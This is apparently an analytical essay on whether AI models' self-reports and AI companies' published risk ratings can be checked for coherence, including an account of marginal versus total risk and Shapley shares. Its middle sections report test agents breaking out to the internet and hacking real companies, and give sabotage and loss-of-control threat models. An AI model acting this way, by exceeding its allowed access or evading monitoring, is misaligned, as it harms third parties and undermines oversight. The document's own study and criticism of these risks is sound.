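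These scales are not comparable. A model that recommends small favors in 80% of cases can honestly say it fully agrees that it "usually" does so, and would score 100% for altruism on the questionnaire. A habit of agreeing could also produce a high score. Agreement counts as selfish for only three of the 15 statements, so a model that strongly agreed with everything would average 5.8, or 80%. Andric mentions this habit as a possible cause of the gap.

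The situations differ too. In one dilemma, the choice is between keeping all of $100 and donating all of it. In another, it is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help, and waiting counts as selfish even though it may be the better advice. To keep the models from hedging, Andric had them advise a friend instead of choosing for themselves, and acknowledges that this changes what the test measures.

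The study therefore can't show that models overstate their altruism by 12 points, or at all. It can still show whether models that claim more altruism also act more altruistically, which requires only that both scales run in the same direction. The correlation was 0.36, but with 24 models the confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, which fits anything from no link to a fairly strong one. Blandfort and Pawar avoided the scale problem by asking for the same rate they measured.

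### What models say about named rivals

Asking about other models by name makes the comparison group clear. Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models answer the plain questions about all six by name, including itself. On the test with forbidden tools, every model denied that any of the six would use them. So at least on this test, the models did not favour themselves over the other five, and they may have been reluctant to accuse any particular model. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the six, gave a range of rates for the same models instead of denying everything.

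When asked about exam accuracy, the models gave different answers about different rivals, but they predicted their own results no better than those of the others. The correlation between predictions and results was +0.16 when models were asked about themselves and +0.15 when they were asked about another model. All five rivals predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

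Other studies have asked models to rate products or work that carries a rival's name. When Lehr and colleagues told each judge its true identity, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both rated the GPT-powered medical chatbot slightly safer than the Gemini-powered one. GPT's lead was only 0.1 points larger when GPT-4o was the judge than when Gemini was, so a loop test would find only 0.1 points of combined favoritism. Across their experiments with job candidates, security software and chatbots, answers favored the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time without instructions to be neutral and 64.9% with them. By contrast, *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no self-preference on average after swapping the model names on cybersecurity plans.

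Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had models play a game against opponents described as "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins, so a player should guess lower the more rational it expects the others to be. Kim concludes that 21 of the 28 models ranked themselves as the most rational, because their typical guess was on average 1.15 points lower against models like themselves than against other AI models.

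But Kim chose these 21 models partly by excluding those whose typical guess was higher for models like themselves than for AI in general, so the average could not have come out below zero. With all 28 models included, the difference shrinks to about half a point.

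## Do AI companies' published risk statements fit together?

Researchers can question AI models about themselves as often as they like, but each AI company chooses when to publish risk statements and how to word them. Two statements can contradict each other only if they concern the same thing, so an observer first has to find out what each company has rated.

### Frameworks without probabilities

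*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the safety frameworks of five companies. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but speak only for themselves. The table shows which versions they examined and whether each company gave the New York City Council a number for worst-case risk at a hearing in October 2026.

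| Company | Framework | What the company looks for | Number for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, March 2025 | The "most likely and consequential" threats at each capability threshold | None |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Catastrophic scenarios it "could reasonably envision" | None |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | "Main foreseeable paths" to severe harm | None |
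| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Capabilities that would let an attacker carry out a threat scenario | None |
| xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework, February 2025 | Scores on public benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Did not attend |

Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks provides for assigning probabilities. The frameworks instead rely on thresholds, which describe what a model can do and so, unlike a probability of catastrophe, need no time span or baseline. When a company reports that a model is below its threshold, the public learns something about what the model can do, but not how likely a disaster is. Companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic's had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July.

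Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk at the council hearing. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, did not attend despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker plans to go to court over it. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the four companies' staff told the council that their systems already improve people's lives and that they are "laser-focused" on safety. The companies may still have internal estimates, because the witnesses worked on policy and may not have known of them.

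### Anthropic's four ratings

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which rate the danger from all its models, including those it uses only internally. The first column of ratings below comes from Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The second comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which updates the August risk report.

| Threat | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
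| Sabotage by a model, later "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" | "Low" |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low, but still not negligible" |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | No new rating; Mythos 5.1 is below the capability threshold |

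These ratings leave out much of what an observer would need to compare them with another company's. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and sets no minimum number of deaths. It also gives no time span for the ratings. Each report covers the company's models as of a certain date, July 15 for the August report.

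Anthropic considers two baselines. One is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. The other, which it calls "absolute", is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This differs from the usual meaning of absolute risk because the industry is hypothetical. If five developers were all as risky as Anthropic, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe could be up to five times Anthropic's own. In February, Anthropic described the risk from automated research as "very low" both for its own models and for this hypothetical industry, so "very low" must cover a range wide enough to include both.

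The four ratings can't be added up to a total for the company either. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 excludes threats in which deliberate human misuse plays a central role, so a criminal's use of the model to attack a hospital's computers would not count toward the sabotage rating. Cyberattacks have no category of their own. The blogger thezvi finds this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document.

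### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. In June, the risk was "low" in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 but "very low" in a later section. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". A reader could apply this set check on words without knowing anything about the model, because two different ratings of the same risk in the same document could not both be right.

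In August, Anthropic raised the risk rating to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. But it added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The disclosures had begun in July, when OpenAI reported that agents in one of its internal tests had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic started to review the records of its own tests. In August, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about three cases in which its models had hacked companies without its knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). According to a follow-up letter from the same office, based on Anthropic's reply, the earliest case dated from April and went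 undetected for about three months.

By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explained that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

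These incidents weaken one part of Anthropic's argument more than the rest. In the *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that people had used its earlier models so widely that it would probably have seen warning signs if those models had been pursuing harmful goals. The absence of such signs is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them. thezvi makes this objection and notes that Anthropic found its own incidents only in a review after OpenAI's disclosure. But a model that attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for a simulated one is not pursuing a hidden goal, so the incidents are better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about its models' goals.

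It is normal to raise a risk rating while still believing the argument for the lower one, because the rating should also reflect the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. With a 2% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%. If the incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 0.6%, even though the argument is the same and still probably right. thezvi also considered "low" the better rating, even for a reader who accepted all of Anthropic's main claims.

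The rating for known weapons rose for a similar reason. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. In both cases the company had learned that its safeguards or monitoring were weaker than it thought, which can happen without any model becoming more dangerous.

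### Better aligned than which model?

A developer that calls its model "our best aligned yet" is comparing it only with the developer's own earlier models, not claiming a lead over rivals. In the September system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behavior overall than Claude Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It also called Mythos 5.1 its "most robust model to date" on a test of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack a model. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic described that model's level of misaligned behavior as similar to Claude Opus 4.8's.

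The company does compare itself with rivals on capability. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.1, set new records on several outside benchmarks, and the rivals' scores come mostly from their own publications or public leaderboards.

If developers A to E each announce that their newest model is safer than their last, all five can be right. The rule that only two of five can be safer than the median doesn't apply, because each developer is comparing its new model with its own previous one, not with the other developers' models.

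The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, ranks the companies against each other in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

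The reviewers mostly judged what companies disclose and promise, not how likely a catastrophe is. They criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. A company could weaken or drop such a commitment and still have a model that poses little risk today.

The institute also sent the companies a survey, and five of the nine completed it. The four that did not reply included all three companies with failing grades. Those three may have received low grades partly because the reviewers had less information about them, or companies that care less about safety may be less willing to answer.

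The ranking also depends on the reviewers' values. Axios notes that several of them are prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, even though publishing them lets customers build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also sees a danger in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. Even if they agreed on the facts, reviewers who shared Mistral's view might have given open models credit for outside scrutiny, while those who fear misuse would probably mark them down because nobody can recall published weights.

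### Low risk now and more than 10% within a decade

Some current and former employees of the companies have given numerical estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). He also judged current models to be low-risk.

These two views can both be right because they cover different models and periods. Hubinger's extinction estimate covers ten years, in which developers will build many new models, while his judgment that the risk is low covers only models that exist now. If both views covered the same models and the same period, they could conflict, because extinction is a kind of catastrophe and can't be more likely than catastrophe of any kind.

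A small yearly risk can add up to a large one if it grows. As an invented example, suppose the industry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction this year, and that chance doubles every year. Over ten years the total risk is just under 10%, and about half of it falls in the tenth year. Someone could correctly call this year's risk very low and still be alarmed about the decade.

The two views could fit together even if the risk didn't grow. Some people would call a risk of about 0.2% a year low, and if five developers each posed that risk every year, the total over ten years would be close to 10%. If "low" means 1 in 10,000 a year, the five developers would account for at most 0.5 percentage points over the decade, and the rest of the 10% would have to come from riskier future models or other developers.

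Anthropic makes the same distinction between present and future models. In the *Sabotage Risk Report*, it warned that its argument from experience with similar models can't establish that all its future models will be safe enough. Its definition of sabotage also separates the two, since the rating concerns the chance that a present model acts in a way that makes a *later* catastrophe more likely, for example by corrupting safety research. In a footnote to the February risk report, Anthropic's example of a very large effect was an increase of at least half in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If the later risk were 10%, that would add at least 5 percentage points. The chance of such an act can be very low even if the risk from other causes is high.

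Former staff gave higher figures at the council hearing. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). The reports give no time span for either estimate.

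The three estimates don't contradict each other. Hubinger's figure for extinction is lower than the others' figures for losing control, which is consistent if people can lose control and survive. Coxon and Turner give different figures, but they may not mean the same event, and even if they do, two people with different evidence can honestly disagree. The three are also a poor sample of the companies' staff, so an average of their answers would not be an industry estimate. Coxon resigned because he thought the risk too high, and Turner left after Google signed a military contract he had opposed, so the hearing probably drew people more worried than their former colleagues.

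### Which of the five checks can be run?

The rank check can't be run on these documents because the companies compare their models' safety with that of their own earlier models. The check requires each company to answer the same question, such as whether its models are safer than the median developer's. Of the nine companies in the index, at most four could truthfully say yes. The index can't supply the missing answers because it is one panel's joint ranking rather than a set of separate answers.

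The companies' risk judgments cannot be checked against the total number of break-ins because nobody stated a probability in advance. According to thezvi, Anthropic's first three break-ins occurred among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If Anthropic had put the chance beforehand at one in a million per run (an invented figure), it should have expected 0.14 break-ins, and the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 2,400 if the runs were independent. If it had said one in 100,000, the chance of three or more would have been 17%, which is unremarkable. But the same configuration error may have affected many runs, in which case they were not independent and the calculation overstates the evidence against the stated chance. Comparing companies would also require one definition of a break-in and the number of runs at each company.

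Comparisons between models work a little better. An observer can check a single company's comparisons for circular rankings, and Anthropic's contain none. Anthropic placed Opus 5 ahead of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ahead of Mythos 5. This check can't show whether the company is biased in its own favor, because grading all Claude models too kindly would leave their order unchanged. Tests by rivals could reveal such bias.

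Only the check that compares several judgments of one object has already produced results. Anthropic corrected the June system card because it contained two ratings of one risk, and METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR and Anthropic also shared a rating of "very low", but such agreement in words proves little unless an observer knows what range of probabilities each rater means.

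Logically linked probabilities are the most frustrating case, because Anthropic's August argument has exactly the structure that a coherence check requires. thezvi sets out its steps. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic then rates the pieces in words:

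| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's rating | Chance that safeguards prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Expected harm "low", with less confidence | "Likely" |
| Unknown, in most situations | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |

From these ratings, Anthropic concludes that the total risk is very low, then raises its rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the probabilities Anthropic attaches to its words, and an observer who had those numbers could check it with simple arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose that "low" means a 2% chance of catastrophe without safeguards, "very unlikely" means 0.5%, "likely" means 80% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. Suppose also that misalignment of the third kind would always lead to catastrophe if nothing prevented it.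 The first two kinds then contribute 0.4% each and the third 0.2%, for a total of 1%, which is half of the 2% assumed for "low". The argument holds if "very low" covers anything up to 1%, but if it stops at 0.1%, the total is ten times too high.

The other threat models give us less to check. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic set out its arguments about automated research and about weapons less formally.

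Shared categories would remove some of these obstacles. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers test their models against the same four categories of risk, publish a summary of the results, and issue a risk report at least every six months. If other companies did so, an observer could at least compare ratings of the same kinds of harm, but still wouldn't know whether "low" meant the same thing in each report unless the companies defined it.

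### The case for words and the case against

A company might prefer words to numbers because these risks are hard to measure. Anthropic calls the threat of novel weapons "inherently uncertain" and describes some assessments of what a model can do as "difficult and subjective". There are no past catastrophes to count, so a published figure of 0.3% could look like a measurement when it was only a guess, and newspapers would probably repeat it without the reasoning behind it. A rating in words directs readers to the argument, which outsiders such as METR can then examine. Anthropic also adds qualifications, such as "with substantial uncertainty", that a single percentage would not convey.

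Collman and colleagues reply that mature industries put a number on their uncertainty even when the number is a guess, and revise it as they learn more. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They expect the objection that critics would attack any number a company gave, and answer that companies should publish numbers largely so that critics can challenge them. Estimates of a poorly understood danger should span a wide range, which a company can publish as easily as a single figure.

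Collman and colleagues mainly object that the frameworks imply more confidence than the companies can have. For example, they insert "we assess to" where Google DeepMind writes about models that "pose risks of severe harm", because a test can miss a dangerous capability. They find the same problem in the lists of threats, since a company that has dealt with every danger it thought of has not shown that the remaining dangers are small. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk was below some stated percentage, but they don't regard ignorance as a reason to leave a danger out.

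Collman and colleagues also suspect that the companies avoid estimating the total risk because an honest estimate might scare off investors and lead politicians to ask whether such companies should exist. This is plausible, but the absence of numbers doesn't prove it, since a company that had no idea of the risk would publish none either. They believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and they expect the companies' estimates to look poorly justified once published. Their finding that the frameworks contain no probabilities doesn't depend on those views, and any reader can check it.

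Collman and colleagues objected that Anthropic had never published a quantified comparison of the risk it causes with the risk it prevents. Anthropic partly answered this criticism in February 2026, when it argued that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but it still gave its risk ratings in words rather than numbers.

Numerical risk estimates can be useful even when they are wrong, because they can be checked against what happens. In the nuclear industry, the world's accident record is evidence against the operators' lowest estimates. If the operators had only called the risk "very low", Fukushima would not have contradicted them, because "very low" does not correspond to any particular number of accidents.

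## What follows when every company says its own added risk is small?

Even a precise number is hard to check if it covers only marginal risk, the risk one system adds to a baseline. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 4.5% with company A's model on the market and 4% without it (invented numbers), the absolute risk is 4.5% and the model's marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points.

How much risk a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the risk was 1% with the tools of 2023, and company A's model would have raised it to 4% if no rival had released anything. The model adds 3 points compared with 2023, but only 0.5 compared with a world that already has its rivals' models. Both figures are correct, and company A can choose which one to publish.

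*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), calls marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, and European transport rules use a similar idea, requiring new systems to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues are concerned about companies using competitors' models as the baseline, and find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

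### Six frameworks that refer to other models

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred to competitors' models, either openly or by implication:

| Company | How other models entered the assessment in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. |
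| OpenAI | It might adjust its safeguards if another developer's model reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable ones. |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower security for a model that could do little more than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
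| Amazon | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools. |

These clauses vary widely in strength. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search, so its clause may have little to do with competitors. Meta's definition is the strongest. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither is necessary for it, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

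Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic wrote that if another developer had already created a serious risk, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI argued that such a developer would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Williams and colleagues suggest a further motive that no framework mentions, which is that safeguards take time and money and may put a careful company at a disadvantage. The argument that a company's added risk is small has some force, because if anyone can download a model that gives competent help with a weapon, a refusal from A's model may protect nobody.

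OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions on its clause for adjusting safeguards in response to another developer. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim, which would give outsiders something to check. If A and B each used such a rule to claim stronger safeguards than the other, at least one would be wrong.

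### What the companies would have to know

To use a competitor as a baseline, a company has to know what the competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who only watches a model's behavior may miss others.

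Such gaps in knowledge can start a decline in safety that nobody intends. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards that score 50 for strength, and each underestimates the other's score by 5 points because it can't see all of the other's safeguards. A believes that B is at 45, so it lowers its own safeguards to 46 and thinks it is still ahead. B then believes that A is at 41 and lowers its own to 42. Both are now less safe, yet each sincerely believes it is more careful than the other. With accurate information, neither could have made the first cut and still thought it was ahead.

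The company also has to know that weakening its safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged, and whether that is true depends on the type of harm. Harm from ordinary use grows with the number of users. In another invented example, a chatbot without safeguards gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000. If A removes the safeguards for its 10 million users, about 100 more people will receive such advice, even though B's chatbot was already just as bad.

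Williams and colleagues say the argument that added risk is small works for deliberate misuse only if the attacker knows about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination. The argument fits loss of control even less well. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk, and escaped models might also help each other.

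The argument that a company adds little risk therefore works best in a narrow case, where a well-informed attacker can already get everything he needs from a model that no one can withdraw. It works badly for accidents, although a company's statement may cover both attacks and accidents.

### The frameworks in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February and changed how the company's safeguards depend on its competitors. Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards for future models but could lower them if rivals lagged behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause when it could not make a model safe enough.

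Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

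In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises that in two situations it will delay a highly capable model until the model is safe enough. The first is when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, Anthropic must also match those competitors' overall level of protection. Neither promise applies if even one of those competitors is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

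The policy also limits how Anthropic can use marginal risk in its reports. The company must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because it adds little risk, the company must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the decision relies heavily on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

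Williams and Freund saw that keeping the old clause would create a perverse incentive, because a company that wanted to release a model would have had reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. The new rules expose that argument to more scrutiny, but the incentive remains because a low figure still makes a release easier to defend.

OpenAI's competitor clause dates from April 2025. The company was still applying the framework in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the document, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new safety documentation as still in progress.

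OpenAI's conduct that summer shows that a company with such a clause doesn't always follow its least careful competitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The company gave its own security incident and Astra's abilities as reasons.

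### Why marginal risks need not add up to the total

A company's marginal risk is the difference in risk between the present world and the same world without its model. Even if every company measures this perfectly, the figures can add up to far less or far more than the total risk.

Suppose companies A, B and C each offer a model, and terrorists need help from any one of the three to carry out an attack. The yearly risk of the attack is 10% if at least one model is available and zero if none is (these numbers are invented). If A withdraws its model, the terrorists use B's or C's, and the risk stays at 10%. A's marginal risk is therefore zero, and so are B's and C's. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the risk, even though the three models together raise it from zero to 10%.

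Now suppose there are only two models and the attack requires both, because A's model can design the weapon and B's can plan how to produce it. The risk is again 10% with both models and zero with either one alone. Removing either model removes the whole risk, so each has a marginal risk of 10 percentage points. These add up to 20 points, twice the total risk of 10%.

If no model lowers the risk, each model's marginal risk lies between zero and the total risk. The marginal risks of five models can therefore add up to anything from zero to five times the total, depending on how the models' effects combine. The sum is close to the total when each model causes harm independently and the risks are small. For example, if five models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, their marginal risks add up to 4.80%, and the total risk is 4.90%. But an observer who doesn't know how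 the risks combine can't assume that small marginal risks must add up to the total, as shares of housework do.

### Two ways to divide the total

If we start from a world without any of the models and record how much each one raises the risk, in order of release, the increases sum to the total. If A released its model first, followed by B and then C, A's model raised the risk from 0 to 10% and the others added nothing. For the two models that are dangerous only together, A's release added nothing and B's added 10 percentage points.

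These figures always add up to the total increase in risk because each step starts where the last one ended. If *r*₀ is the risk before any release and *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the risks after each of three releases, the sum is (*r*₁ − *r*₀) + (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + (*r*₃ − *r*₂), which simplifies to *r*₃ − *r*₀. This holds whether the models are interchangeable, independent or dangerous only together.

The Shapley value removes the influence of the actual order. It is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. It assigns to each model the average of what it would add over all possible orders of release. For the three interchangeable models, there are six orders, and whichever model comes first adds the whole 10 points:

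| Order of release | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The three values add up to 10 because each row adds up to 10. The two models that are dangerous only together can come in two orders. The later model adds 10 points in either order, so each model has a Shapley value of 5.

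The two methods differ more clearly in a mixed case. Suppose the attack requires A's model and either B's or C's. A's model adds 10 points in the four of six orders where it doesn't come first, so its Shapley value is 6.67. B's model adds 10 points only in the order A, B, C, so its value is 1.67. C's value is also 1.67, because its model adds 10 points only in the order A, C, B. The table compares the methods for all three cases, assuming the models came out in alphabetical order.

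| What the attack requires | Marginal risks (A, B, C) | By order of release | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |
| Both A and B (no C) | 10, 10 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| A with either B or C | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 6.67, 1.67, 1.67 |

In the last row, the marginal risks happen to add up to the correct total, but A's marginal risk makes up all of it, even though the attack also needs help from B or C.

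### Is either division fair?

Dividing the risk by order of release describes what each company's decision changed at the time. This seems reasonable if A released the first dangerous model and B and C only followed. But an identical model released a week later would count as harmless, which would reward a company for waiting until a rival had gone first. The method is also a poor guide to what should happen next, because it assigns all 10 points to A's model even though withdrawing that model now would not reduce the risk at all.

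Shapley proved that his value is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, models that play the same role get equal shares, and a model that never changes the risk gets none. Fourth, when there are two separate dangers, each model's share of the combined risk is the sum of its shares of the two. These rules are attractive for dividing a cost, but they take no account of what anyone knew or intended, so a company that released its model after a warning gets the same share as one that couldn't have known, if their models play the same role.

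A company's share can also change because of what others do. In the earlier example of an attack that requires both A's model and B's, each has a share of 5 points. If C releases a copy of B's model, the example becomes the mixed case. The total risk is still 10%, but A's share rises to 6.67 points although A did nothing, and B's falls to 1.67 because C copied its model. With ten interchangeable models, each has a share of only 1 point, so every company could again say that its part is small.

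The calculation also needs the risk for every possible combination of models. For five models there are 32 combinations, most of which will never exist, so nobody can observe their risks. Calculating by release order needs only six figures, one before the first release and one after each of the five.

Courts have faced the problem of several sufficient causes before. Williams and colleagues describe a miner who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. The miner would still have fallen ill if any one mine were removed, so each has a marginal effect of zero. If responsibility were assigned by order of employment, the second mine would bear all of it. The Shapley value gives each mine a fifth, because each is second in a fifth of the possible orders. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every company liable for failing to protect the miner,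 even though no single company's precautions would have prevented the disease.

The courts in this example are asking whether each company failed in a duty, which its numerical share of the harm doesn't establish. I would treat both divisions as ways of accounting for the harm, not as measures of blame. For that purpose, dividing by order of release has the advantage of describing events that took place.

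### Ten small steps

Companies can also add a lot of risk through a series of releases that each look acceptable. Suppose companies A to E each release two models in a year, and every release adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe (these numbers are invented). If each company's rule is to release a model only if it adds less than 1 point, all ten models pass, and together they add 5 points.

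Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. The limit fails because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, even if no company makes a mistake or acts in bad faith. In practice the limit is also vaguer than 1 point. It was a "small" increase in Anthropic's old clause, and it is an increase that is not meaningful in OpenAI's.

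A limit on the total increase since a fixed date would catch the problem at the third release, which brings the total to 1.5 points. It would also put the whole burden on the third company, although its model adds no more risk than either of the two before it. The companies or a regulator would still have to decide how to share the permitted risk.

Some frameworks already use fixed baselines to judge what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, compares the help a model gives with known biological or chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. With a fixed baseline, a company can't excuse a dangerous ability by pointing out that last month's models were nearly as good. But these thresholds apply to one model at a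 time, so they don't limit the combined risk from ten models that each stay just below them.

### When marginal claims can be checked

An observer can check companies' claims about marginal risk against a total if all the companies use the same baseline and add their models in the same order. As with absolute risks, the claims and the total must also cover the same harm, period and models. Withdrawing a model or making a major change to its safeguards counts as another step in the order, and may lower the risk.

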